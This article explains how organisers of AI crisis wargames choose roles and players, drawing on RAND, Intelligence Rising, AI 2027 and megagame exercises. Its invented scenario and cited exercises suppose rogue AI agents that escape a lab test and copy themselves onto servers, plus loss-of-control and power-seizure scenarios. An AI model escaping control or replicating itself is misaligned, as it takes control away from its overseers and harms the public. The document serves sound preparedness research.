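# Casting players and choosing roles for simulated AI governance crises

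## What is an AI crisis game, and what does its cast decide?

An AI crisis game is an exercise in which people take roles, such as a defence minister or the head of an AI company, and make decisions as a simulated AI emergency unfolds. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) sorts these emergencies into four classes: loss of control over an AI system, concentration of power, AI combined with biology, and AI combined with cyber operations. Think tanks and university researchers run such games, and AI companies hold their own in private. Curi (2026) reported in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other firms were gaming out the aftermath of a catastrophic AI event, most likely a cyberattack.

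The method comes from the military. Two Prussian officers, von Reiswitz and his son, developed the modern wargame in the 1820s, and other armies soon copied it. Businesses and emergency services now use it too. Researchers at Oxford and Cambridge began role-playing the future of AI in 2017.

### How a game runs

A game starts from a scenario, which is a background story plus the event that opens the crisis. A facilitator, who runs the game, briefs the players on the scenario. Each player makes the decisions of one role, meaning an actor or office that the game represents. In each turn, the players take in the latest news, argue or bargain, and commit to a decision. The facilitator then works out the results and opens the next turn with them. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2020) describes early AI games in which each turn stood for a year or two and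 had separate phases for negotiation, secret actions and public actions. Crisis games tend to cover days or weeks instead. A common format is the tabletop exercise, a discussion-based game that usually lasts a few hours.

The group holds a debrief after the last turn. The facilitator reveals whatever stayed hidden during play, and the players say how well they met their role's goals and which outcomes they found hard to believe. Avin and colleagues consider this part crucial because it lets the players correct the facilitator's biases and gaps in knowledge.

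A game differs from a seminar in that players face the consequences of their decisions. NATO Allied Command Transformation's *NATO Wargaming Handbook* lists three essentials: players make decisions, something resists them (a live opponent, a scripted event, a shortage), and they must respond to the results. By that standard, some AI exercises are borderline. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports a rogue-AI exercise by the research organisation RAND in which the second turn brings the same news whatever the players advised in the first. The players must revisit their earlier advice in light of the new facts, but they cannot make the crisis better or worse.

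Where decisions do have effects, the facilitator may determine them by judgement, roll dice, consult a table of outcomes or ask the players to agree. Avin and colleagues concede that the results of their unstructured games depended heavily on the facilitator's picture of how the world works. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Wargaming Handbook* (2017) warns that whoever adjudicates can become a "dominant player". This matters for casting because the facilitator also speaks for every actor without a player. For example, if nobody plays China, the facilitator has to answer for Beijing when the American players call.

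### Two choices that people tend to run together

The cast of a game consists of its roles and the players who hold them. The organisers therefore decide both which actors to represent and who plays them. Professional handbooks treat these decisions separately. *War Gamers' Handbook*, by Burns, DellaVolpe and colleagues, is the guide of the US Naval War College's gaming department, and it treats the number of sides and the players as separate design choices. CNA's *Wargame Pathologies* (2004) likewise lists participants, scenario and rules as separate elements of a game, each of which can go wrong on its own.

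Organisers can change the players but keep the same roles. RAND ran its scenario, with small adjustments, with four groups, each playing the same committee of US cabinet members. One group consisted entirely of current and former government people, and another was mostly junior analysts. AI firms, insurers, think tanks and students have all played the four-team game Intelligence Rising in much the same form. Repeating a game with different players does not automatically show what the change of players does. Smith and colleagues pooled the four RAND runs (a run is one complete playing of a game with one group) to find common themes. They mention that two groups discussed the public's reaction but do not say which two, so a reader cannot tell whether the composition of the groups made a difference.

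A player need not be human. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) describes a wargame in which AI players handled a border dispute between two nuclear-armed nations. This would not count as a wargame under the NATO handbook's definition, which reserves the word for human decisions. But casting a language model raises the same issue as casting a student or a retired general, which is how closely the player's decisions resemble those of the person who would really hold the office.

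### One cyberattack, two casts

An invented example shows what happens when the same kind of player takes different roles. On a Monday, attacks with no ransom demand stop card payments in six countries and shut down the pumps at several waterworks. By Friday, investigators conclude that the attackers are AI agents, programs that act on their own for long periods. The agents escaped from a test at an American frontier lab, a company that develops the most capable AI models. They are still copying themselves onto servers, including Chinese ones.

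In the first version, twelve policy analysts in one room play US principals, the top officials who take part in the final decision. The role-play is light, so each player represents the interests of an office without imitating anyone who has held it. The facilitator chairs as national security adviser and presents three options. The government could order the lab to switch off its data centres, give Beijing the technical evidence and ask for joint action, or raise military readiness in the Pacific in case a rival exploits the confusion. The Treasury's player objects that a shutdown would also disable the software banks are using to defend themselves. The Pentagon's player does not want to hand over evidence that exposes how US agencies watch foreign networks. After forty minutes, the players advise the president to send Beijing a trimmed version of the evidence and to ask the lab for its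 engineers. The facilitator announces that Beijing will talk and that the lab is cooperating.

This is a one-sided game, meaning that its players represent one government or organisation and the facilitator or script determines what everyone else does. It is still one-sided if its twelve players disagree with one another, because they all advise the same president.

For the second version, the organisers recruit another twelve analysts from the same player pool and put them in three rooms, with four playing the US government, four the Chinese government and four the lab. The events are the same, but each team gets its own briefing. The lab's team knows that an employee flagged the faulty test two weeks earlier. The Chinese team knows only that the hostile traffic comes from American addresses. The American team again sends trimmed evidence. The Chinese players notice the gaps, suspect that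 the missing pages would reveal an intelligence operation, and demand the lab's own logs. The lab's players stall because they fear lawsuits. The Chinese players then cut their country's data links to the United States, and the American players have to decide whether that is self-protection or a hostile act.

The game here is multi-sided because different people play each rival actor. The American advice was the same in both versions, but anyone who wanted to reject it could do so only in the second.

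| What the organisers want to know | One room of US principals | US, Chinese and company teams |
|---|---|---|
| What would a cabinet advise, and what would it ask first? | Yes, with the quarrels between departments | Only in part: four people, and much of their time goes on negotiating |
| How might rivals read an American offer and reply to it? | No: the facilitator writes the reply | Yes, as these players understand their roles |
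| What does Washington do after a refusal? | Only if the script contains one | Yes, if the other players refuse |
| Would the real Chinese government or the real lab refuse? | No | No |
| How likely is such an attack, and would a shutdown stop it? | No: the organisers assumed the answers | No, for the same reason |

RAND's actual exercise was a one-room game, and its results have the limits suggested by the middle column. In all four runs, the players called cooperation with China vital once they learned that an AI was loose, and they wanted a back channel to Beijing in place beforehand. Some also wanted a quick way to draw on the expertise of AI labs. These findings are useful evidence of what people in the American seats would ask for, but not of whether they would get it.

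The three-room version helps with that, but less than it appears to. Adding a role gives someone a decision to make, but does not ensure that they are a good stand-in for the real decision-maker. If the four people in the Chinese room are analysts from Washington, their refusal shows how Washington analysts imagine Beijing, and they may be mirror-imaging, meaning they assume a foreign decision-maker reasons as they do.

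The organisers could also keep the three rooms and replace the analysts with retired officials. If they changed both the rooms and the people and the crisis ended differently, they would not know which change was responsible. Even with one change at a time, a single pair of runs is weak evidence, because two groups of the same kind often make different decisions.

### What people run games for

*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, by Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024), summarises one scheme with four types of game for informing policy. The NATO handbook has only two types, learning and analytic. For AI crises, it is most useful to distinguish four purposes: teaching, exploring possibilities, rehearsing a response and testing a hypothesis.

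A teaching game succeeds if its players come to understand something new, and it may not matter much whether their decisions were realistic. Elizabeth Bartels, co-director of RAND's Center for Gaming, calls the benefits of games for military education well documented. Avin and colleagues designed their AI game partly to train developers and policy staff.

Exploring means looking for things the organisers had not thought of, such as an option, a misunderstanding, or a question no agency can answer. In the invented cyberattack, they might discover that trimmed evidence looks worse to its recipient than no evidence. One surprising run is enough to add something to the list of possibilities to consider, but it doesn't show how probable that possibility is. The UK Ministry of Defence holds that a wargame can illustrate only that something is plausible.

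People who rehearse already have a plan, or at least a job to do in the crisis, and want to practise beforehand. OpenAI told Curi that its teams work through a range of scenarios in "preparedness exercises". The organisers watch for missing telephone numbers, unclear authority and steps that take a day when the plan allows an hour. Rehearsal overlaps with the other purposes, since people also learn something when a plan fails.

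Testing a hypothesis is the most demanding of the four. To test whether American principals share evidence more readily when a back channel to Beijing already exists, the organisers would give the channel to some groups and not others, keep the roles, scenario and player pool constant, and compare many runs. As a step in this direction, Smith and colleagues suggest that future groups might be given the ability to trace the attack quickly, which the first four groups lacked. But human decisions make every run different, and the NATO handbook calls wargames "not reproducible". The Hoover Institution, which is building an open archive of wargames, values them for explaining why players reached an outcome and argues for looking for patterns across many games.

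A game's purpose also shapes what it produces. War on the Rocks' *Getting the Most out of Your Wargame* advises sponsors that broad questions tend to yield areas for further analysis, while focused questions tend to yield more specific hypotheses. The UK handbook repeats a 1966 recommendation by Francis McHugh of the Naval War College to decide whether a game should mainly give its players experience or give other people information, because one game seldom does both well.

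### Why AI crises are hard to cast

The roles in a conventional war game are fairly obvious because states have the armies. In an AI crisis, states and companies each hold some of the relevant power. A government can order a shutdown or speak to a foreign capital, but the people who understand the runaway model probably work for the company that built it. RAND's players noticed this while playing the cabinet. Gruetzemacher and colleagues add that states keep catching up with the effects of the last generation of AI. Leaving out the companies therefore removes people who may know more than the cabinet does. Including the companies creates a different problem. Avin and colleagues found in their early games that most players have some idea of what a US president cares about and can do, but far fewer know this about a technology chief executive or the head of an AI lab.

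Nobody has managed a full-scale AI crisis, so organisers can't invite people who have been through one, as they could for a game about a bank run. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) describes loss-of-control scenarios as prospective, with little direct historical evidence on how conflict affects their likelihood. Curi's report treats the first significant real-world harm from unsafe AI as still to come, even though criminals already use AI tools to break into banks. The NATO handbook requires players to be "qualified and informed" in the area they represent, but people can meet that standard only in part for this kind of emergency. One player may have handled a large cyberattack, another may have negotiated with Beijing, and a third may have trained large models. Experience of one kind of AI crisis also may not carry over to another. The government and the lab can plausibly work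 together against a cyberattack, but one of them may be the threat in a power-concentration scenario.

Experience also becomes outdated. After 43 games over nearly four years, Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that the pace of progress makes it very difficult for experts and non-experts alike to follow the overall picture, and admit that their own gut reactions lagged behind the products companies released. An official who left an AI post two years ago may know exactly how a cabinet meeting goes but be quite wrong about what the system under discussion can do. Partly for this reason, RAND sets its exercises only 12 to 18 months ahead and tells players to assume that technology and geopolitics have not changed much in between. RAND began running its rogue-AI scenario in spring 2025 and set the crisis in late 2025 or early 2026, dates that have already passed.

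## Which companies and governments get a seat?

Most roles in published AI crisis games come from the US government, the Chinese government and a few large AI companies. Organisers differ on how many of these actors they assign to players and how many people share each role.

Four games show the range of casting choices. Intelligence Rising had eight individual roles in the version Avin and colleagues described in 2020, and four teams in the version Gruetzemacher and colleagues described later. The AI Futures Project runs an exercise based on AI 2027, its forecast of superhuman AI by the end of that year. The AI researcher Steven Adler has published an account of playing in it. RAND's Day After exercises, which include its rogue-AI game, seat every player on the US Principals Committee. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) describes a simulation the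 think tank held alongside a technology symposium in Washington.

| Game | Roles that people play | What the facilitator or script supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Rising, 2020 | Eight people: the Chinese president and defence minister, the US president and defence secretary, and the chief executive and head of AI lab at both Tencent and Alphabet | All other countries and companies |
| Intelligence Rising, later | Four teams: two states and two technology companies, plus another company if enough people come | All other countries and companies |
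| AI 2027 exercise | About a dozen people, among them a US president, a chief of staff, one person for the whole AI safety community, and the AI | The pace of AI progress, and any actor without a player |
| RAND's Day After | Ten to sixteen people on one US committee, with the facilitator as national security adviser | China, the companies, allies, the public and the AI |
| Institute for Security and Technology | US departments and agencies, such as the CIA and the State Department, and foreign actors, such as China | The frontier lab where the crisis starts (the published account names no company role) |

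### What the players can and cannot do

RAND's list is the narrowest, and it suits the study of advice inside one government. A session takes two hours and the players need no preparation, so the organisers can repeat it often. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* reports hundreds of simulations. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten sessions, with 119 people, of one scenario about an AI-generated virus. Every group working on a scenario gets much the same news in the same order, which makes their discussions fairly easy to compare. In a multi-sided game, two groups may face quite different crises by the third turn because their rivals acted differently in the second.

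RAND's Two Moonshots scenario, like the invented one-room game, has nobody who can answer the committee. Players first learn that the Chinese Communist Party has approved a $200 billion programme to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) within a year. In the second turn, a leading US company announces that it has passed a threshold it regards as AGI, and asks for government support. Predd, Chessen and Smith report in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (2025) that players in the six runs had to judge whether these technical claims were true. If someone had played the company's chief executive, they could have asked for a demonstration, or attached conditions to the support and seen whether the company accepted. Some players wanted to speed up American development and others preferred an understanding with Beijing, but neither group could find out how a Chinese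 team would have responded.

There is some reason to distrust an answer that a facilitator improvises for Beijing. Avin and colleagues cite research by Green, Graefe and Armstrong on predicting the decisions people make in conflicts. Experts and novices both did badly when asked to imagine themselves in another person's position, which is what a facilitator writing China's reply alone has to do. Groups that took the roles and interacted with each other came much closer to what the real parties had decided. This is a reason to seat rivals, but the research wasn't about AI emergencies, so it doesn't show how much accuracy a seat would add in this field.

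In Intelligence Rising, rivals can surprise one another. Each team chooses up to two policy actions per turn and divides its research effort among possible projects, without knowing what the others have chosen. The facilitator then resolves all the choices at once. A government may discover that a company it trusted spent the turn on something unexpected, which can't happen in RAND's format unless it is scripted. But the game represents each organisation only coarsely. It tracks "soft power", "hard power", "cyber power" and a budget as numbers (Gruetzemacher et al.), and a state's foreign policy for a turn has to fit into two actions.

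The AI 2027 exercise covers more kinds of actor. Its organisers have also run it with roles for China, frontier labs and Europe. Each half-hour round represents a few months, during which the AI becomes more capable at the pace of the forecast. People can use such a game to explore how a president, a lab and a safety community might deal with very fast progress, but not to find out whether progress will be that fast.

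The Institute for Security and Technology gave seats to several US agencies and to foreign actors, so intelligence officers and diplomats could disagree, for example, and China could respond. The crisis began with ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at a frontier lab, and the players struggled to establish what had happened, as real officials probably would. But nobody played the lab, which is a large gap for a crisis that starts inside a company. No player could decide whether to volunteer the logs, withhold them, or lie about them.

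### One person as a company or a state

When one player represents a whole company, the company does whatever that player decides. No board can dismiss the chief executive, no investors want their money back, and no engineers might resign or talk to a newspaper. This makes the game quicker, but it also makes companies look more unified and more obedient to their leaders than many are.

The 2020 version of Intelligence Rising went slightly further by separating the chief executive from the head of the AI lab. Avin and colleagues saw stable alliances between governments and companies and between governments, and they also mention alliances between heads of AI labs. The game had one lab in each country, so an alliance between lab heads would cross the Pacific and might bypass both chief executives. They had played only a few games with these roles, so their observations are weak evidence of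 how often such alliances would form. But nobody could have observed one if a single person had played all of Alphabet and another all of Tencent.

To create something like a real internal conflict within a company, organisers have to give its players different goals and some power to obstruct each other, not just add more players. *Thoughts on AI Safety Megagame Design* discusses *The Endgame*, a large-scale game with three players each for OpenAI and the US government. If the three players on a team have the same goal and the same information, they may argue about tactics, but they remain one actor. In the invented cyberattack, where the lab's four players stalled because they feared lawsuits, one could be a safety chief with a White House telephone number and another an investor who controls the next payment. The lab might still stall, but the safety chief could call the White House and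 make the delay impossible to sustain.

The same goes for governments. When a single player is president, ordering a shutdown easily becomes the same as achieving one, unless the facilitator objects. In all four runs of RAND's rogue-AI scenario, Smith and colleagues found, the players on the committee wanted to shut down infected machines but doubted that the government could. They noted that officials would need help from the companies that build and operate these systems. Some of those companies would be foreign, since many of the robots might be imported. The 2020 version of Intelligence Rising gives each side a president and a defence chief, who can disagree about using force, but it has no roles for the departments that would have to carry out a civilian shutdown.

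Giving every organisation a full staff would create too many pairs of negotiators. Four roles make six possible pairs, eight make 28 and twelve make 66. With a dozen players and half an hour per round, most pairs will never have a proper conversation. It seems better to assign several players only to the organisation the game is about. In a game about whether a lab would report an accident, the lab needs several players with conflicting interests, but one may be enough to represent the president.

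### Actors without a seat

The clearest known omission is start-ups. Intelligence Rising used established companies such as Google, Microsoft, Baidu and Tencent. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that by modelling only big firms they missed the start-ups that went on to lead development. The organisers have since adjusted the teams. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* names OpenAI and DeepSeek as typical company teams, with Google as a possible addition. A start-up's player also needs a briefing that fits the role, because a company that depends on outside money and rented computing power can take different risks from one with a profitable search engine, and has different people to fear.

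A fixed list also has no place for a company that becomes important halfway through. Avin and colleagues mention that some players founded new organisations during the game, which is one solution. Another would be to keep a player in reserve to bring in as a new competitor.

Middle powers usually have no players of their own, partly out of habit. One of Avin and colleagues' early free-form games had just three players, who played the presidents of the United States, China and the EU. Outside AI, CNA gave Brazil, India, the EU and Africa their own teams in a 2015 game about food shocks, along with a team for business and investors.

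RAND has since taken its format to Europe, with middle powers in the seats. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) describes sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each, fifteen to twenty senior officials acted as their country's cabinet while criminals used FlowGPT, a fictional AI model with government backing, for cyberattacks. The officials worried about the political cost of moving against a developer they had funded, and about depending on that developer's own account of the risks. They also debated whether to share intelligence only with a few trusted allies or more broadly. An American committee might never raise some of these questions, because its game includes allies only as people to call. But the European sessions had no American player who could refuse if the French cabinet asked Washington for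 help.

In the second turn of the European scenario, a competitor released an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. It had the same capabilities as FlowGPT and few safety restrictions, so the officials lost most of their leverage over FlowGPT's developer. A script handles this competitor well because it has already published the model by the time the players hear of it, and it cannot recall the copies. If the organisers want to know whether a developer could be persuaded not to publish, they have to give the developer a seat before the release.

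Chip makers are missing from every list in the table, although the hardware supply chain came up in some of Avin and colleagues' early games. Leaving them out is probably harmless in a crisis that lasts a week, since a change in chip deliveries would come too late to affect much. Over several years, a chip maker with customers in both countries might matter more than a second software company. It would also have commercial reasons to resist both governments.

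The 2020 version of Intelligence Rising had named roles for militaries. In the team version, armed force depends largely on how much hard power a team has and spends. A player can still raise practical objections to a strike, but nobody has that job. This weakens any game where governments may attack data centres, because the results will depend on how easy such an attack seems to the players ordering it.

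Legislators have played in games that had no role for a legislature. *Red Kraken*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes an exercise in which members of two House committees played "Washington" against an AI agent that played Beijing. They were presumably making an administration's decisions, and no one played a Congress that could withhold money from them. Leaving out Congress may not matter much in a game about a fast cyberattack, but in one about the concentration of power, it could remove the main domestic obstacle to a president or company trying to take control.

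Many private actors also have less obvious influence. *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit* (Cibralic, Predd and Girven, 2026) draws on interviews, existing research and five RAND exercises to identify what businesses and civil society could do about AI risks under existing law. Cloud providers can maintain procedures for escalating a problem. Investors, insurers and large customers can demand safety measures before they sign. RAND has also run a version of its format in which players act as business and civil society leaders, according to a 2026 summary on the discussion site Society Speaks. An insurer would have little to do in a week-long emergency because most of its influence works through contracts that take months to negotiate, but a cloud provider might be able to disconnect the affected machines the same day.

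### When the seating produces the finding

Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that when two of the four seats are American and two are Chinese, players tend to form national blocs, and the Chinese company and the Chinese state often act as one. Dividing the seats this way makes blocs more likely, so the result can't be read simply as a forecast. Real blocs are still plausible, because governments can pressure companies at home and a company may want protection from foreign spies.

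Four teams can split into two pairs in only three ways: by country, by type (governments against companies), or crosswise, with each government joining the other country's company. If teams paired off at random, a third of the games would end in national blocs. The cast also encourages pairing by country, because each government has only one company under its jurisdiction and each company has only one home government. No second American company competes for Washington's favour, and no European government offers either company an alternative to its home country. One team speaks for the whole of China's government, so no ministry can side against the national champion.

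Role names may themselves influence players. Avin and colleagues cite experiments in which people with the same data made different forecasts depending on their role, and interpreted the same briefing material in ways that suited their side. A player assigned "Tencent" may cooperate with Beijing because the role seems to require it. Changing the list of roles would not settle whether players are right to picture Chinese companies this way.

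To separate these explanations, the organisers would have to change which companies and governments are included and see whether the same blocs form. The easiest change is to add a second American company, which Intelligence Rising already does when there are enough players. If Washington then supported one company and the other looked for partners abroad, that would suggest the earlier bloc formed largely because each country had only one company. If both companies still sided with Washington in most games, that explanation would be less plausible. Adding a chip maker that sells to everyone, or a European government with something to offer, would be a harder test.

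Another variation is to keep the four teams and their legal powers but remove the names, so that players see State A and Company C. If the same blocs still form, they would seem to come from the powers and incentives in the game, and if they don't, that would suggest they came from players' beliefs about the United States and China. Each variation needs a fair number of runs with the same kind of player. The existing 43 games can't be used for this comparison, because their format stayed largely the same and the findings come from the reflections of three senior facilitators.

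Even if the same blocs formed under every seating plan, that would only tell us reliably about how players behave. Claims about real companies would need evidence from outside the game, such as cases in which a company complied with its government at a large cost, or fought it. The debrief can help find such cases. If a player says "they could have revoked our export licence", somebody can check whether the government has that power and has used it. An answer like "We were both Chinese" leaves much less to check.

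Other results of Intelligence Rising deserve the same suspicion. Axios quotes the finding that a race usually develops between the companies, which stress safety to governments but often give it low priority internally. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say that the game specifically deals with race-like conditions, so it is not very surprising that races develop. The neglect of safety is more interesting, but it could partly result from company teams having no player responsible for safety. A simple way to test this would be to give one player that job and the right to delay a release. Governments that fall behind in these games sometimes turn to military action, and it would be useful to know whether they still do when they first have to persuade an ally or a legislature.

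In one-sided games, the script can have the same effect as the choice of players. The company in Two Moonshots asks the US government for support, so its alliance with the state is part of the scenario. In the European exercises, the state has already funded the developer. The officials' reluctance to act against FlowGPT is therefore evidence of what worries a government that has tied itself to an AI company, but not evidence that governments will form such ties.

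### How to decide who gets a seat

A company or government needs a player if its choice could change the outcome, given the kind of crisis and the time it covers, and a script couldn't supply that choice. If its choice matters but is easy to specify in advance, it can go into the script. Those whose choices wouldn't change the outcome can appear in the news or be left out.

The answer to the second question depends on what the organisers want to learn. If they are studying what Washington does after a Chinese refusal, they can script the refusal. If they want to explore whether and why Beijing might refuse, scripting it would decide the answer in advance. Suppose the game covers one week and the question is whether the governments and the lab manage to work together. For the escaped agents in the invented cyberattack, the test might then turn out as follows.

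| Actor | Could its choice change the outcome? | Could a script supply the choice? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lab that built the agents | Yes: it has the logs and the engineers | No: its cooperation is part of the question | Seat, with several people |
| Chinese government | Yes: some of the agents run on Chinese servers | No, for the same reason | Seat |
| Cloud provider | Yes: it can disconnect machines | Probably: it obeys a legal order after a delay | Script |
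| Ally with infected data centres | Perhaps: it could refuse to shut them down | Unclear | Script two different replies and compare |
| Open-weight developer whose model is already public | No: it cannot recall the copies | Not needed | News item |
| Chip maker | No: deliveries take too long | Not needed | Leave out |
| US Congress | Little within a week | Yes: a hearing or a public demand | Script |

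A different crisis would call for different players. If a company's leaders were using AI to take over a government, Congress, the courts and military commanders would all face decisions that could not be scripted in advance. In a game about a ten-year race, the chip maker would probably deserve a seat, and the cloud provider's delay of a few hours would not matter.

Organisers can easily test doubtful cases like the ally by comparing two scripted replies. They tell some groups that the ally will shut down its data centres and others that it refuses. If the groups give much the same advice either way over several runs, the organisers can leave the ally without a player. If the advice changes, a player should make the ally's decision instead of the organisers.

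They can also keep a list of everyone the players try to call. RAND's notetakers already record which capabilities players wish they had, and several of these wishes are for missing roles: a Chinese contact, the owners of infected networks, the foreign manufacturers of robots. The next version could add the roles players asked for most. This method finds only actors that players have thought of, so it might well have missed the start-ups too.

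## How can publics and AI systems be given a part?

The American public and a runaway AI agent can both change how a crisis ends. Frightened people can empty their bank accounts or vote a government out, and an agent that has copied itself onto servers in six countries may react to whatever the authorities try. But neither the public nor the agent holds an office with known powers that organisers can list on a briefing sheet, as a president or a chief executive does.

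AI companies face the problem of representing the public in their own rehearsals. The executives in Curi's report of October 2026 were preparing for a public and political revolt. They imagined that an attack would cut off banking, the internet or even power and water, and that an already wary public would then turn on the industry, its leaders and President Trump, who has been reluctant to regulate it. Many insiders expected a major event within six to twelve months, although OpenAI says it does not treat its scenarios as inevitable. The planners assumed that Democrats would gain power in the midterm elections and move fast to shut AI down, and they prepared mainly by educating members of Congress. Curi doesn't mention anyone playing the public. If nobody does, the executives may encounter the revolt only as bills they can lobby against, and get no practice in dealing with customers who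 cancel or crowds outside a data centre.

### A team for the public

The most direct way to give the public a part is to have some players represent it. D. Scott Phoenix did this in *The Endgame*, a megagame, which is a game for dozens of people in many teams. About forty people played three rounds of it at a test in Berkeley. Alongside the teams for OpenAI and the US government, three players were "The Public" and three were "Capital", the investors who fund the industry. The Public's players complained and worried for two rounds, then launched some sort of coup against the US government, but the game ended before anyone found out whether it worked.

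A game designer who took part argues in *Thoughts on AI Safety Megagame Design* that the rules were at fault. The rules treated states, companies, investors and the public as uniform modules that take the same kinds of action in the same amount of time. This roughly suits a government, where a few people in a room can decide to do something, but not a public, whose members mostly act separately and put pressure on governments through elections, markets and protests. *The Endgame* gave its Public no votes to cast and nothing to buy or boycott, but asked it for an action every round like everyone else. Three people in that position will probably either sit idle or act with the coordination of a junta, and these three did first one and then the other. No resource system limited what players could do, so the Public could declare a coup as easily as OpenAI could declare a new model.

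The critic considers the public the hardest role to model and suggests two ways to do it. One is to let a large group of spectators play the public, with votes, small amounts of money and the freedom to found companies or movements. The other is to cast individuals as labour leaders, human rights leaders or anti-AI leaders, each with power over a block of people. Leaders are easier to play because the other teams have someone to bargain with, but they make the public look more obedient than it is. In a game, a strike ends when the labour leader settles with the White House, but real strikers sometimes ignore the settlement.

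Phoenix doesn't seem to have replied publicly, but the critic reports Phoenix's reasoning that the game should be "granular, but not too granular" and had to be very quick to teach. The game was intended for a conference session for AI executives. The defence is decent for that purpose, since an executive may well learn more from three angry people across the table than from a number on a board. But it wouldn't justify citing the coup as a finding about the American public.

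Some versions of the AI 2027 exercise give the public an even smaller part. The listing for a session in Montréal, *AI 2027 Tabletop Exercise*, offers "the press and public" as a single role. The same player then reports the news and reacts to it, and so can't be fooled by a false report. That is a serious loss in a crisis where much of the danger comes from people believing false things. The critic would separate the two roles, as in the megagame *Watch the Skies!*, where one player runs a news network and writes hourly bulletins based on interviews with the others.

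### Scores and dice

Intelligence Rising represents the public mostly through a global stability score. Gruetzemacher and colleagues write that it starts at 7 out of 10 and can fall to 2 or 3. The 2020 version had a similar score for "world chaos", which covered various harms from AI, including the possibility that hype would distract states from inequality or climate change. A score needs no player, and it captures the way many small decisions by different actors can add up to a dangerous situation that none of them intended, which a team playing the public easily misses.

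But a score of 3 doesn't show who is angry or what they want. A wave of bank withdrawals and a war scare might both lower the score to 3, although they call for opposite responses. Stability also differs from consent, because a public can be furious while its government remains secure.

The organisers also have to decide in advance how many points each event takes away, which requires a large assumption about public opinion. The early game with three presidents that Avin and colleagues ran made the same assumption in words instead of points. It ended in 2035 with unemployment at 17.1 percent and an announcement that people were mostly content because of social services such as a universal basic income. People might be content in those conditions, but the facilitator had determined the effects of the players' actions, and no player represented anyone who had lost a job.

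When a game represents public trust as a number, players can also start aiming for the number itself. *Rehearsing the Future* describes a digital crisis game in which a single player must maintain public trust while an AI game master controls every other character. Officials who play it learn that they can lose the public's trust. But if the game awards points for reassuring statements whether or not they are true, officials also learn to reassure people.

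Intelligence Rising decides US elections by rolling dice, with adjustments for the state of the world, and uses similar checks in place of Congress. Dice reflect the way leaders lose office for reasons they can't control, and the way a company that has befriended one administration may soon have to deal with another. But the adjustments can mislead players. Suppose the president's party stays in power on a roll of 4, 5 or 6, a one in two chance. If the facilitator subtracts two from the roll because of a blackout, the party needs a 6, and its chance falls to one in six. Players may leave convinced that a blackout would ruin a president, when the result only reflects the size of the penalty someone chose. Few past elections can help in choosing that penalty, since no country has voted after an AI catastrophe.

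Rolling dice to decide an election leaves out the candidates' platforms. A candidate played by a person could promise to close the labs, forcing the companies to respond months before the vote. In a crisis that lasts a week there may be no election, and the organisers then need another way for the public to influence events.

### Checking the public against polls

Organisers can at least compare their invented public with a real one. In May 2026, an Economist/YouGov poll cited in Axios' *An AI hate wave is here* (2026) found that over 70 percent of Americans thought AI was advancing too quickly. Other YouGov polling found that negative views of AI rose from 34 percent to just over 50 percent in three years, so a role sheet from 2023 would be well out of date. Young people's views have changed faster. Gallup figures in The New Republic's *The AI Industry Is Discovering That the Public Hates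 It* show that the share of Generation Z who feel excited about AI fell from 36 to 22 percent, while the share who feel angry rose from 22 to 31 percent.

In the May poll, 68 percent of Republicans and 77 percent of Democrats thought AI was moving too fast. A game that made Republican voters relaxed about the pace of AI would therefore be wrong about most of them. Designers might make Democratic voters angry and Republican voters enthusiastic if, like the company planners, they expected the push to shut down AI to come from Democrats. The parties' politicians may still want very different remedies.

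According to Axios, executives at several frontier labs were surprised by how negative public opinion was. If people like them play the public in a company's rehearsal, or write the briefing for whoever does, the simulated revolt may be much too mild.

Even a well-chosen team of three would be a poor sample. If 70 percent of a population thinks AI is moving too fast and the organisers draw three people at random, the chance that all three think so is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about one in three. In those games the large minority who disagree would have no voice. Organisers also usually take whoever came to the event rather than drawing people at random, and in Berkeley that meant people with an unusual interest in AI.

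The wording of a survey question also matters. Axios' *AI labs don't seem to care that consumers hate them* (2026) cites a Pew survey in which half of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI, well below 70 percent. A player who saw only the 70 percent figure might play a hostile public, while one who saw only the Pew figure might play a divided one.

All of this is about Americans, and opinion differs by country. People in much of Asia, for example, tend to be more enthusiastic about AI. A single score for global stability averages over these differences. In the invented cyberattack, Americans might blame the lab while people in China blame the United States. The two publics could be equally angry and still push their governments in different directions.

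Polls also measure opinion in ordinary times. Someone who thinks AI is moving too fast might still oppose a shutdown that disables the software protecting their bank. A better method for the invented attack would be to show the Friday news to a panel of ordinary people between turns, ask whether they would support a shutdown and what they would do on Saturday, and pass the answers to the three rooms. With sixty people drawn at random, a result of 50 percent would have a margin of error of about 13 points either way. The written answers might be more useful than these percentages because they could include worries the analysts hadn't thought of. However, the panelists' own taps would still be running, and people are not very good at predicting what they would do in an emergency.

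A game can provide evidence about the public only if some members of the public play people like themselves. The AI 2027 team wants to build an online version of its exercise for up to millions of people, as it explains in *Help the AI 2027 team make an online AGI wargame*. If those players take the roles of presidents and chief executives, their decisions will instead show how ordinary people imagine power is used.

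### Civil society

Campaign groups, charities and unions are easier to cast because they have leaders and budgets, but organisers still tend to give many of them to a single player. Steven Adler's *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk* (2025) describes a session in which one man played the entire AI safety ecosystem. Real safety organisations disagree about whether to work with the labs or campaign against them, and a company can exploit that disagreement by consulting only the friendlier ones. A company in the game can't do this when one player represents them all. Avin and colleagues admit a wider gap in their own game, which takes the perspective of powerful actors and neglects people with marginalised standpoints.

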